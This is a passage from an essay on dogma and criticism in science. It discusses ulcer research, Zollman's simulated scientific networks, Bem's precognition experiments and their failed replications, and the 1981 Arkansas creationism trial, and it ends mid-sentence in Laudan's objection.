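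John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner who died in 1980, has a better claim to be a victim of dogma. In 1958 he began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics, and he eventually claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. In 1967 he asked the Greek health minister for a trial in which 50 patients would take his pills and 50 would receive the usual treatment. He wrote that he could understand the professors' refusal to approve his medicine, but not "their refusal to test it". The authorities turned him down, and the following year the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas.

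Atwood thinks Lykoudis was probably treated unfairly, but points out how much he looked like a quack. Lykoudis relied on testimonials, kept no usable record of outcomes, and could not say which bacterium he was killing. Many people with worthless cures also ask for trials, and nobody can run them all. Still, a trial of 100 patients would have been cheap for such a common disease. The government refused him one, and his medical association then punished him for distributing and publicising the treatment. Together they enforced dogma in the institutional sense, even if nobody involved was especially closed-minded.

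### Zollman's simulated scientists

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used the ulcer case to illustrate a different explanation, in which nobody is stubborn or careless. In his view, Palmer did an apparently careful study, everyone who read it sensibly turned their attention to acid, and so nobody collected the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. Zollman built computer models of this kind of situation, published in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains how they work.

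In the 2007 model, each scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods. Everyone knows that the old method, A, succeeds half the time. The new method, B, succeeds with probability 0.501, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 0.501 or 0.499. Each starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, those above 0.5 try B 1,000 times and the others use A, which teaches them nothing about B. Each scientist then sees her own results and those of her neighbours in a network, and updates her belief by Bayes's theorem. If someone gets $k$ successes in 1,000 trials of B, everyone who sees them multiplies her odds that B is better by

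$$\left(\frac{0.501}{0.499}\right)^{2k-1000}$$

With methods this close, about 46 per cent of batches contain fewer than 500 successes and so give misleading evidence against B. Suppose a scientist's belief is 0.52 and she sees a batch with 485 successes, which is ordinary bad luck. Her belief drops to 0.49, and she switches to A. If everybody switches, nobody will produce new results on B, and the group will stay wrong permanently.

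Zollman compared groups of three to ten scientists in three networks. In the cycle, the scientists form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbours. The wheel adds a scientist at the hub who exchanges results with everyone. In the complete network, everyone sees everything. Zollman found that the complete network settles on an answer fastest but is wrong most often, while the cycle is slowest and most reliable. He also ran every possible network of six scientists and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results discourages only a few scientists, and the others go on testing B and can later win them back.

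A short calculation shows how often a complete network can fail. All its members see the same data, so whoever is most confident in B at the start stays the most confident, and research on B ends only when she gives up. If her initial belief is $m$, the chance that she ever drops to 0.5 is at most $(1-m)/m$. Averaged over random starting beliefs in a group of $N$, this comes to

$$\frac{1}{N-1}$$

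which is 11 per cent for ten scientists and 1 per cent for a hundred. A large group is likely to contain somebody who will take a great deal of discouraging.

Zollman explored that kind of stubbornness in his 2010 model, in which scientists can consider any success rate. Each starting opinion consists of two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which work like successes and failures remembered from earlier experience. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the scientist's estimate is

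$$\frac{\alpha+s}{\alpha+\beta+n}$$

Someone who starts with $\alpha=\beta=4$ and sees 8 successes in 12 trials raises her estimate from 0.5 to 0.6. With $\alpha=\beta=44$ she raises it only to 0.52.

When Zollman drew these numbers from between 0 and 4, the cycle again did best. When he raised the upper limit to about 3,000, groups of seven did equally well in all three networks. At 7,000 the complete network did best, and many groups in the sparser networks had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a community needs temporary diversity of opinion. Either limited communication or stubbornness can supply it, but a group with both may never settle the question.

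Zollman's model gives an explicit mechanism by which Popper's useful dogmatist, and the uncritical members of Rowbottom's critical group, could help science. But his stubborn scientists take every result into account and will change their minds if they see enough contrary results, so they are not dogmatists in the sense Popper's critics object to. He has shown that slow learners can help a group, but not that people who would never change their minds can.

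### How far the result depends on the settings

Zollman had written that the networks rank in the same order whatever the settings. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model at least 10,000 times for each combination of settings and found that the cycle's advantage often disappears. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials a round, it is below two percentage points when B's success rate is 0.51 and disappears at 0.525. It also shrinks as the group grows. With 100 scientists and a rate of 0.501, the cycle reached the right answer in every run and the complete network in 99.12 per cent, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

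Sparse communication therefore helps only when the problem is hard, either because the methods are nearly equally good, the group is small, or each batch of data is small. Scientists would least want to ignore one another's results under those conditions. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that a group could instead demand more data before it drops a theory, or keep some members working on the less popular option.

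Researchers have found similar limits when they changed other parts of the model. Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld let the simulated scientists sometimes try the method they think is worse. The cycle still does better if the scientists do this rarely, but the complete network does better if they do it often. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) simulates learning on networks taken from real settings. Groups in those simulations agreed on the wrong answer only in the complete network and only on the harder problems, and even then only in isolated cases.

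*The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022), an economics paper, models another way communication might do harm. People who expect to see other people's results have less reason to run a risky experiment themselves, so a well-connected group can produce less new knowledge even while it spreads existing knowledge better. The scientists in Zollman's model don't reason this way, because they always use whichever method looks best at the moment.

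Ulcer treatment was not a hard problem in Zollman's sense, in which two methods are difficult to tell apart because their success rates are close, such as 50 and 50.1 per cent. The relapse rates were 8 and 86 per cent, and a single trial of about a hundred patients was enough to show the difference, but almost nobody ran such a trial for decades.

### Did Palmer's study stop the research?

Zollman's explanation requires that a fair number of researchers were studying bacteria before 1954 and that Palmer put them off. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this by searching for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 that the medical database PubMed lists under the causes of peptic ulcer. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contain the string "acid", while only four mention bacteria as a possible cause, three of them only in a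 list or in passing. Research on bacteria had almost stopped before Palmer's study, so the study can hardly have been what ended it.

The search leaves out work in other languages, and PubMed's coverage of the early 1940s is thin. But Radomski and colleagues also explain why researchers would have lost interest. Rosenow's failures had discredited the search for a germ. From 1943 the surgeon Lester Dragstedt was treating ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid, with good results. Soldiers in the Second World War developed ulcers in unprecedented numbers, which drew attention to stress. Many doctors had also come to think that ulcers have several causes at once, so, unlike Zollman's scientists, they were not choosing between two methods.

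Radomski and colleagues add that when many people read a mistaken study, more of them can notice the mistake. Yet nobody seems to have objected to Palmer's stain, perhaps because hardly anyone was working on stomach bacteria and had a reason to. Radomski and colleagues also doubt that Zollman could easily replace his example, because scientists who wrongly reject a good theory usually remain divided about it. Geologists did reject continental drift for decades, but their attitudes could explain that as well as the spread of a misleading result could. The model still shows how a group of reasonable people could go wrong, but it now lacks a clear historical example.

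Correcting the history makes the earlier neglect harder to excuse. Zollman holds that researchers dropped the bacterial theory because of strong but misleading evidence, but on the corrected account most had dropped it before that evidence existed. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer argued in 2014 that the theory was worth pursuing in the 1950s, since its supporters could have answered each of the main objections, including Palmer's. Researchers kept finding bacteria in stomachs, before and after 1954, but did not think they helped cause ulcers and still believed that healthy stomachs are sterile. This resembles Polanyi's suppressed nucleation, because researchers dismissed the findings one at a time. The belief in sterile stomachs was easy to test, but for about thirty years very few people thought it worth testing properly.

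### Do opponents have to die?

The physicist Max Planck, who began quantum theory, wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up used to it, not because it convinces those opponents. If he was right, science as a whole may accept theories provisionally while individual scientists hardly ever do.

In 1978 the philosopher David Hull and his colleagues Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond used the reception of Darwin's *Origin of Species* to test whether older minds are more closed. If they are, age should predict who accepted evolution and how quickly. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance, a correlation of about 0.3 at most. But the people who still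 rejected evolution at the end were about ten years older on average than those who had accepted it, so the journal slightly overstates the result when it says the study found that age had no influence.

Most of these scientists came to accept that species evolve, a change of mind that the deaths of opponents cannot explain. Planck's view might better fit the reception of natural selection, Darwin's account of *how* species evolve. Many of the scientists who accepted evolution doubted natural selection, and biologists did not generally accept it until the 1930s and 1940s.

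Other cases count against Planck. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier points out that chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory within a few years once he had worked it out properly, although Joseph Priestley held out. Plate tectonics went from speculation to the textbooks in about a dozen years, and in a study mentioned by Hektoen International, older geologists accepted it sooner than younger ones. Gastroenterologists took about ten years to accept *Helicobacter*, also too short a time for a new generation to replace the old one.

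Eminent scientists might hold a field back without being closed-minded, if other people stay away while they are in charge. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for this in the life sciences. They identified 452 leading researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They grouped the literature around these researchers' recent work into a total of 3,076 small subfields, using software that compares the content of papers and ignores who wrote or cited them. They then compared the change in each subfield's output after a death with the change over the same years in 31,142 similar subfields whose leading researchers were still alive.

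After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while everybody else published 8.6 per cent more. After five years the increase had made up for the decrease. Judging by citations, the extra papers were unusually good. The number of papers by non-collaborators among the most cited 1 per cent in biomedicine rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least cited quarter did not increase. Many of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central topics, but the growth came from papers that cited none of its existing literature.

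Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders out by controlling grants and journals. Only about three of the 452 were sitting on an NIH panel that judges grant applications, and few edited journals. The effect was largest where the star had been especially distinguished, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. But after a star's death, fewer outsiders came in where the star's former collaborators could restrict access to grants or journals, or where the field was tightly knit.

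In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". But outsiders wrote roughly nine-tenths of the papers in these subfields while the stars were alive, so the stars had hardly closed the subfields off. The team also counted papers and grants, and did not measure whether anyone had refused to hear an argument. A star who welcomed every objection could have had the same effect if the people with the best objections had chosen to work on something else.

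## Precognition experiments: whether institutions enforce criticism

Counts of papers and grants cannot show whether a journal ever refused to print an objection. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, among the most prestigious in its field, did so in 2011. It had published nine experiments as evidence that people can sense future events. Three psychologists repeated one of them, found no effect and submitted their results. The editor rejected their paper without review because the journal did not publish replications.

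### Bem's nine experiments

Daryl Bem, a well-known social psychologist at Cornell University, conducted the experiments. In *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011), he took established psychological effects and reversed the order of events, so that participants responded before the event that was supposed to influence them.

In the first experiment, students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side only after they had guessed, so they should have been right half the time. With ordinary pictures they were right 49.8 per cent of the time, and with erotic pictures 53.1 per cent. The erotic pictures produced 828 correct guesses out of 1,560, which is 48 more than the 780 expected by chance.

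Other experiments were subtler. People normally judge a picture to be pleasant more quickly if they have just seen a pleasant word, and Bem found the same effect when the word came afterwards. In the last two experiments, students saw 48 words and typed all those they could remember. The computer then picked half of the words at random for them to practise. The students had remembered slightly more of these words than of the others.

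| Experiment | Participants | Effect size $d$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding erotic pictures | 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2. Avoiding unpleasant pictures | 150 | 0.20 | 0.009 |
| 3. Words shown after pictures | 100 | 0.26 | 0.007 |
| 4. The same, with fixed words | 100 | 0.23 | 0.014 |
| 5. Getting used to unpleasant pictures | 100 | 0.22 | 0.014 |
| 6. The same, with erotic pictures added | 150 | 0.15 | 0.037 |
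| 7. Getting bored with neutral pictures | 200 | 0.09 | 0.096 |
| 8. Recalling words practised later | 100 | 0.19 | 0.029 |
| 9. The same, with more practice | 50 | 0.42 | 0.002 |

Here $d$ is the average departure from chance divided by how much participants' scores varied, and $p$ is the probability of a result at least this favourable if there is no precognition. Psychologists usually call a result significant if $p$ is below 0.05. Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results, and the average $d$ was 0.22, which is small. Bem used one-tailed tests, which count only departures in the predicted direction and so roughly halve $p$.

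This was careful work by the standards of the time. Bem had calculated how many participants he needed, checked his random number generators, and run sessions in which a computer did the guessing. He kept the statistics simple because he thought sceptical readers would suspect a hidden flaw in anything unfamiliar. The editors explained in an accompanying note that their job was to review papers rigorously, not to endorse hypotheses. Few scientists were persuaded, but *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* recounts that the paper made people distrust psychology experiments in general. Bem had used the same procedures and statistics as many of his colleagues, and if those methods could show that students see the future, they could show almost anything.

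Bem cites an old survey of 1,100 American professors in which 34 per cent of the psychologists called such phenomena impossible, compared with 2 per cent of the other professors. Max Born had the same attitude to Dayton Miller's work, and people can hold it without doing any experiments. The journal was more open-minded than many of its readers when it accepted the paper, but much less open-minded when it received the replication.

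### What happened to the replications

In *Failing the Future* (2012), Ritchie, Wiseman and French repeated Bem's ninth experiment, which had the largest effect and which he had expected to be among the easiest to replicate. They used his software and registered their plans in advance. They ran the experiment at three British universities, each time with 50 people, as many as Bem had tested. If the effect was as large as he reported, the three experiments together had a 99.9 per cent chance of detecting it. Participants instead remembered slightly fewer of the words they later practised than of the words they did not ($p = 0.83$).

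After the first rejection, the three tried other journals. The *British Journal of Psychology* sent the paper to two reviewers. One was Bem, who had reservations, and the editor turned the paper down. *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for novelty, published it in March 2012.

A rule against printing replications protects everything a journal has published, whether or not its editors believe it. Such a rule is dogma in the institutional sense. It protected Bem's precognition paper only partly. The journal had printed a critique of his statistics alongside the paper, and late in 2012 it published seven failed replications by another team, with more than 3,000 participants. But Bem's result was famous, and an ordinary finding about, say, mood and memory would seldom have attracted one replication, let alone ten.

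Bem and his supporters replied with a meta-analysis of 90 experiments, again called *Feeling the future*, which found an overall effect. It separates the recall experiments from the others on the grounds that the others require judgments too quick for reflection. In 2011 Bem had predicted that the recall experiments would be easy to replicate and that those with erotic pictures would be harder. The new distinction reversed this prediction after the recall experiments had failed. But it was not quite ad hoc in Popper's sense, because it implied that an experiment like the first, with the curtains, should work.

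### How flexible analysis produces false positives

If there is no precognition, eight significant results out of nine need another explanation. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, chance would produce them in about one of every three billion sets of nine experiments. But the rate is 5 per cent only if the researcher decides on one test beforehand and carries it out once.

Suppose that a researcher shows people five kinds of picture, as Bem did in his first experiment, and would count success with any of them as precognition. The probability that at least one test comes out significant by chance is

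$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

Now suppose that she looks at the results after 50 participants and, for any test that is not yet significant, looks again after 100. Each test then has two chances to succeed, which raises its false-positive rate from 5 to about 8 per cent. The probability of having something to report becomes

$$1 - 0.92^5 \approx 0.34$$

She need not be dishonest, since each choice can seem reasonable at the time and she may never notice that different data would have led her to choose differently. In a simulation published in 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn combined four common liberties of this kind and got false positives 61 per cent of the time.

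At a false-positive rate of 34 per cent, the chance of eight or more successes in nine experiments would still be only about 1 in 900. At 61 per cent, it would be about 1 in 13. Flexible analysis could therefore explain Bem's results, but only if there was a lot of it or if some failures also went unreported.

Nobody can now say which choices Bem made. He reported several alternative analyses to show that the results did not depend on any one of them, and he disclosed a small experiment that had found nothing. But several critics noticed a warning sign in the table, where the smallest experiment has the largest effect and the largest experiment has the smallest. This pattern would appear if a researcher stopped whenever the results became significant, since an effect has to be about 0.24 to be significant with 50 participants but only about 0.12 with 200. Bem had set himself a minimum of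 100 participants, yet the ninth experiment had 50. Ritchie and colleagues add that whoever corrected the students' misspelled words could see which ones were practice words. Bem answered that the corrections made very little difference.

Even researchers with nothing to gain from a result get different answers from the same data. *Same Data, Divergent Results*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 social science papers. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect size, though 74 per cent reached the original conclusion. The average effect size fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

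### Meehl's paradox

The American psychologist Paul Meehl had a more basic complaint, which would hold even if everyone analysed their data perfectly. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), he observed that better experiments make it harder for theories to pass tests in physics but easier in psychology.

A physicist's theory predicts a number. If astronomers can measure the turning of Mercury's orbit to within half an arcsecond instead of five, a theory that predicts 43 arcseconds has less room for error. A psychologist's theory usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another. The psychologist tests this by trying to reject the *null hypothesis* that the first group will not score higher.

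Meehl thought that two groups of people almost never differ by exactly zero. He and David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota school-leavers, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religion and interest in woodworking. They found that 91 per cent of the possible pairs of variables were significantly related. With enough people, a psychologist can therefore expect to find a difference whatever theory is being tested, and a worthless theory will correctly predict the direction of the difference about half the time.

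Suppose that two groups really differ by a twentieth of a standard deviation, for reasons unconnected with the theory. With 50 people in each group, a theory whose predicted direction was chosen by coin toss passes the usual one-tailed test less than 6 per cent of the time. With 10,000 in each group, it passes about 49 per cent of the time. In Popper's terms, the larger sample makes the test less severe.

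Meehl (1990) pointed out that physicists and chemists use significance tests to check the value their own theory predicts, so a significant discrepancy counts against the theory, whereas in psychology a significant result counts in the theory's favour. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) partly blamed psychology's practice for the way theories in its softer areas fade as people lose interest, without ever being refuted.

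The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a similar criticism of Bem in *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science*. Bem tried to refute somebody else's hypothesis, that precognition does not exist, and counted each success as support for his own, rather than risking a precise prediction. When a replication fails, researchers who work this way explain why they have not been falsified instead of celebrating the falsification.

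Deborah Mayo, who had criticised Dorling's use of probability, objected in the same exchange that Gelman was blaming null hypothesis testing for a misuse of it. A significant result can be good evidence for a claim if the result would have been unlikely had the claim been false. For example, longer survival in a well-run drug trial can be good evidence that the drug works, because patients would probably not have lived longer if it did nothing. In her view, the mistake is to jump from a statistical effect to a theory that the experiment has hardly tested. Gelman agreed that this was a mistake, but thought it so common that it was what most people meant by null hypothesis testing.

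Bem's experiments are useful because Meehl's paradox does not fit them exactly. If precognition does not exist and a computer picks the side at random after the guess, the true success rate is 50 per cent, so larger samples do not help a false theory to pass. Social class and upbringing cannot explain a positive result either, which leaves precognition, a fault in the procedure or luck.

Gelman's objection fits better. Bem predicted success rates above 50 per cent for unpleasant pictures, because seeing them repeatedly would make them less unpleasant, and below 50 per cent for erotic ones, because repetition would make them less exciting. When the rate for neutral pictures fell to 46.8 per cent in sessions with ten exposures, he suggested that these had become boring in advance. He then tested that idea in a seventh experiment, as Popper would have wanted. The result was not significant,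 and he wrote that he should have kept flashing the pictures too briefly for people to notice. No result in the paper led him to doubt precognition itself.

### How much of the literature survives

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published the results of repeating 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the replications did. The effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the originals.

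*Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large project, published in *Nature*, which found that results in economics, education, business, sociology and political science held up about as often as those in psychology.

By Popper's rule about stray reports, a single failed replication does not yet refute a finding, and it can be as misleading as a single successful experiment. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, examined 274 effects that the SCORE project had tried to replicate in the same six fields. The project had used thirteen methods for deciding whether a replication succeeded. With samples of the usual size, none could reliably decide this from one original study and one replication. Combining each original with its replication, and correcting for bias in the original, still left some effect in 59 to 81 per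 cent of the pairs, depending on the method. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original. This suggests that published papers more often overstate a real effect than report one that does not exist.

Journals have also changed how they select papers. Under *preregistration*, researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data. In a *registered report*, the journal reviews this plan and promises to publish the paper whatever the results. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* was already using a version of this format in the 1970s.

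In 2021, Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. More than half of the registered reports were replications, perhaps of findings that people already doubted, but even among the new studies only half supported their hypothesis. Authors may also save their riskier ideas for registered reports because publication doesn't depend on the results, which would itself be an improvement. If 96 per cent of a discipline's published predictions are supported, either the predictions are very safe or the failures are going unpublished.

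### Testing Bem's effect with Bem's help

After the meta-analysis, the curtain experiment was the strongest evidence for precognition. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, set out to repeat it in a way that neither side could dismiss afterwards. They recruited a panel of 15 people who thought that Bem's results were evidence of precognition and 14 who did not. The panel, which included Bem, agreed after two rounds of review on the design and on what to conclude from each possible outcome. Kekecs's team wrote these conclusions before collecting any data.

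The researchers designed the test to be very likely to detect a true success rate of 51 per cent or more, well below the 53.1 per cent Bem reported. They would draw a conclusion only if four separate statistical tests agreed. Experimenters had to send in a video showing that they could follow the procedure. Each guess went straight to a public website, where nobody could delete it unnoticed, and outside auditors inspected the project.

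Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, who made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures. They were right 49.89 per cent of the time, about 40 fewer correct guesses than chance would give. The experiment was 24 times as large as Bem's, and all four tests favoured chance over precognition.

Some parapsychologists hold that believers in psychic powers ("sheep") score above chance while sceptics ("goats") score below it, so the two groups' results cancel out. Kekecs and colleagues checked this too. If some people were consistently good or bad at guessing, those who did well on odd-numbered trials should also have done well on even-numbered ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores was almost zero (0.026).

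Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, went further, with 26,483 participants in three studies. In the first, people were right 49.48 per cent of the time, which was below chance and so the opposite of Bem's effect. The team noticed this only when exploring the data, so they preregistered a second study to test it, as reformers recommend. With 127,000 guesses, the success rate was again below chance, at 49.65 per cent ($p = 0.013$). In a third study, with 217,800 guesses, it was 50.07 per cent. The team concluded that the second result was more probably a false positive or some other product of the method than a psychic effect.

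Preregistration makes false positives rarer, but someone still has to repeat the experiment, and in this case had to do it twice.

### Which reforms put a theory at risk

Open data and shared computer code are useful because they let others check that a paper's numbers follow from its data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes an attempt to recompute the results of 64 recent articles in that journal. Teams could fully reproduce 58 per cent of them from the final dataset and 28 per cent from the raw data. But this check covers only the calculations, so Bem's results would have passed if his arithmetic was right, as would an astrologer's results if they were correctly calculated from good records.

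Preregistration goes further, because it keeps the false-positive rate at the nominal 5 per cent, but it doesn't make a vague hypothesis more precise. A psychologist can preregister the prediction that one group will score higher than another, test 10,000 people in each, and follow the plan perfectly, yet still run only the weak test that Meehl criticised. Larger samples, the remedy some reformers favour most, make that test easier to pass.

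With registered reports, a journal promises to publish a study before it knows the results, so it cannot apply the rule that kept Ritchie's team out of Bem's journal. This ensures that the public hears about a failed prediction. It does not oblige authors to give anything up when a prediction fails, although a reviewer can ask at the planning stage what result would count against the theory. Popper put this question to the Freudians, and authors find it harder to evade before they have seen the data.

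The design Bem helped to write exposed the claim of precognition to the greatest risk of refutation. It specified a success rate, 51 per cent, that was small enough for believers to accept and large enough for the experiment to rule out. It also specified in advance which results would count against them. The claim that this experiment reveals precognition failed, but the agreed conclusion allowed that precognition might depend on some unknown condition or be too small to detect. Duhem would have expected this, and no journal policy can stop a determined believer from blaming an auxiliary hypothesis.

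It also cannot make the believer describe the result candidly. *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task* reports another test, in which the researchers failed to replicate Bem's findings but confirmed one of their own hypotheses, about an interaction between participants' and experimenters' beliefs. They presented the study as part of a "progressive research program". One confirmed interaction among several failures is weak support for that label by Lakatos's standard.

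### Yudkowsky: rules for people who cannot be trusted

In his May 2008 essay "Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality", the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that science has strict rules because individuals can't be relied on to reason well. He says a good reasoner can sometimes work out which theory is probably true from the available evidence, but the rules still require a decisive experiment because people who trust their own judgment so often deceive themselves.

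He nevertheless thinks the rules are too lenient. In *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that at eighteen he had a bad idea and felt virtuous because it made a new prediction and he was willing to test it. Five years later he realised how bad it was. The rules of science would have allowed him to spend ten years testing it, provided he admitted his mistake at the end. He writes that "there is no known procedure you can follow that makes your reasoning defensible", and applies this even to his preferred method, reasoning by probabilities.

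Peter Turney, a reader with a doctorate in the philosophy of science, replied that the "Science" in the essay was essentially Popper's version, which later philosophers had criticised and revised. The essay is also a little unfair to Popper, who never promised that following his rules would make anyone right. But Yudkowsky accurately describes how researchers can treat a method as a guarantee. Bem's paper had novel predictions, proper controls and significant results, and it satisfied the reviewers.

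Yudkowsky thinks the initial improbability of precognition should have stopped them. Some of Bem's first critics said the same, and reanalysed his data with Bayes's theorem. Bem and his colleagues answered that the critics had started from unrealistically low probabilities. If individuals choose the starting probability for themselves, the psychologists who thought precognition impossible never have to look at an experiment, and believers can reject every negative result.

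To deal with the disagreement, Kekecs and colleagues made three of their four tests Bayesian, each with a different assumption about how large the effect would be if it existed. One assumption came from Bem and two colleagues, and another from the results of his original experiment. The team would count the data as evidence for precognition or for chance only if all three tests favoured the same one by at least 25 to 1. All three favoured chance by at least that much, so readers had to draw the same conclusion from the experiment whether or not they accepted Bem's assumptions about the effect.

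## The Arkansas creationism trial: openness to revision as a mark of science

Unlike Kekecs's panel, which agreed in advance which results would count against precognition, members of the Creation Research Society agreed that nothing would count against Genesis. The society was an American organisation for people with scientific training who reject evolution, and to join they had to affirm that everything the Bible asserts is "historically and scientifically true". In December 1981 a federal court in Little Rock, Arkansas, heard evidence on whether people who work under such a commitment are doing science.

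### Act 590

The governor of Arkansas had signed Act 590 that March, requiring the state's public schools to give "balanced treatment" to "creation-science" and "evolution-science". Legislators defined creation science by six claims: that the universe and life began suddenly from nothing; that mutation and natural selection are not enough to explain all living things; that plants and animals change only within the limits of the "kinds" originally created; that humans and apes have separate ancestors; that a worldwide flood helps explain the Earth's geology; and that the Earth is relatively young. Creationist writers put the Earth's age at 6,000 to 20,000 years.

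In *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education*, Judge William Overton (1982) traces the Act to Paul Ellwanger, a respiratory therapist in South Carolina who circulated a model bill. Ellwanger had admitted in a letter that "we're not making any scientific claims for creation". The Arkansas Senate passed his bill after a few minutes' discussion, and a House committee gave it a fifteen-minute hearing at which no scientist spoke.

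Clergymen, parents, a biology teacher and several organisations sued, arguing that the Act broke the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to establish a religion. Under the test that courts then used, a law needed a secular purpose, its primary effect could not be to advance or inhibit religion, and it could not entangle the state excessively with religion. Overton found that the Act failed all three requirements. The definition of science mattered only to the second. He reasoned that a major effect of the Act would be to advance religion and that, since creation science was not science, the Act would have no other real effect.

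### What Ruse told the court

Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, testified for the plaintiffs. In *The Arkansas Creationism Trial Forty Years On*, Ruse (2021) recalls that their lawyers were reluctant to put a philosopher on the stand but did so because creationists had been reading Kuhn. Creationists could argue that if evolution and creation are rival paradigms, and moving between paradigms takes something like a leap of faith, then schools have no rational grounds for preferring one. The lawyers answered Kuhn with Popper, although Ruse was not a Popperian and said so in court.

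Michael Ruse told the court that science explains things by natural laws, that its theories are testable and that its conclusions are tentative (*Testimony of Dr. Michael Ruse*, McLean v. Arkansas Documentation Project). Asked about falsifiability, he said that evolution would be in trouble if geologists found mammals in very old rocks, then no mammals for billions of years, and then mammals again.

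Ruse accepted that scientists who get a contrary result check the data, repeat the experiment and try to fit the result in before they consider dropping the theory. He compared a well-supported theory to a criminal conviction. If someone else commits the same crime a week later, the court will look hard at the verdict. If the convicted man's mother says on her deathbed twenty years later that he didn't do it, the court may give her statement little weight. This is close to how astronomers treated Uranus's orbit and how physicists treated Dayton Miller's results. It leaves room for a good deal of stubbornness, since Ruse required only that a scientist be prepared to say at some point that "enough is enough".

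He said creation scientists would never reach that point. He cited the society's pledge, and a book by two creationists who wrote that a Christian interprets the evidence of rocks and fossils in accordance with the Bible. He also complained about the word "kind", which biologists do not use as a unit of classification. Creationists could not deny that English moths had become darker as soot blackened the trees they rested on, so they said this was change within a kind. Ruse called the idea an ad hoc device. Witnesses for the state could not agree on how many kinds there were, and one suggested anything from 100 to 10,000. Without a definition, creationists can say that any change biologists observe is within a kind, so the claim that kinds have fixed limits rules out very little.

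### Overton's five features

Overton took his list of the "essential characteristics" of science from Ruse and the other scientific witnesses:

1. It is guided by natural law.
2. It explains things by reference to natural law.
3. It is testable against the empirical world.
4. Its conclusions are tentative.
5. It is falsifiable.

Overton held that a sudden creation from nothing meets none of the requirements about law and testing, because it depends on a supernatural act. He then considered the creationists themselves. Henry Morris, a leading creationist, had written that God's word is the only source of true information about the creation, because God was there and we were not. Overton said that people may approach an inquiry however they like, but they can't call their method scientific if they "start with the conclusion and refuse to change it", whatever the evidence. He added that a theory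 isn't scientific if it is "by its own terms dogmatic, absolutist, and never subject to revision".

The features do not separate true theories from false ones. One of the state's own witnesses, the astronomer Chandra Wickramasinghe, believed that comets had brought life to the Earth. Overton thought this theory met the requirements for science even though few scientists accepted it. (Wickramasinghe did the state little good, since he also testified that no rational scientist would believe the Earth was less than a million years old.)

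Overton was more lenient with geologists than with creationists. Robert Gentry had found tiny haloes of radiation damage in granite that seemed inconsistent with the usual methods of dating rocks. Overton noted that scientists regarded the haloes as "a minor mystery which will eventually be explained", and he did not object. Newtonians regarded the orbit of Mercury in the same way, and a creationist could ask why he may not set aside the dates of rocks too. Part of the answer is that the dating methods had a long record of agreeing with one another, while nobody had built a theory of a young Earth on the haloes. The other part is that a geologist who sets aside one result has not pledged, as the creationists had, to set aside all the others.

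### Laudan's objection

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, agreed that creationism did not belong in biology lessons, but wrote in 1982 that the court had reached that conclusion "for all the wrong reasons". He objected to three parts of Overton's list.

The first is testability. Creationists say that the Earth is a few thousand years old and that a flood once covered it. Scientists have tested both claims and found them false. Calling creationism untestable implies that it makes no claims about the world, which protects it from the strongest objection, that the evidence is against it. Ruse, the witness Overton relied on, came close to conceding the point. In cross-examination published by the McLean v. Arkansas Documentation Project, he agreed that people can study the Earth's age, its geology and the ancestry of apes without invoking miracles. He added only that creation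 scientists don't do so.

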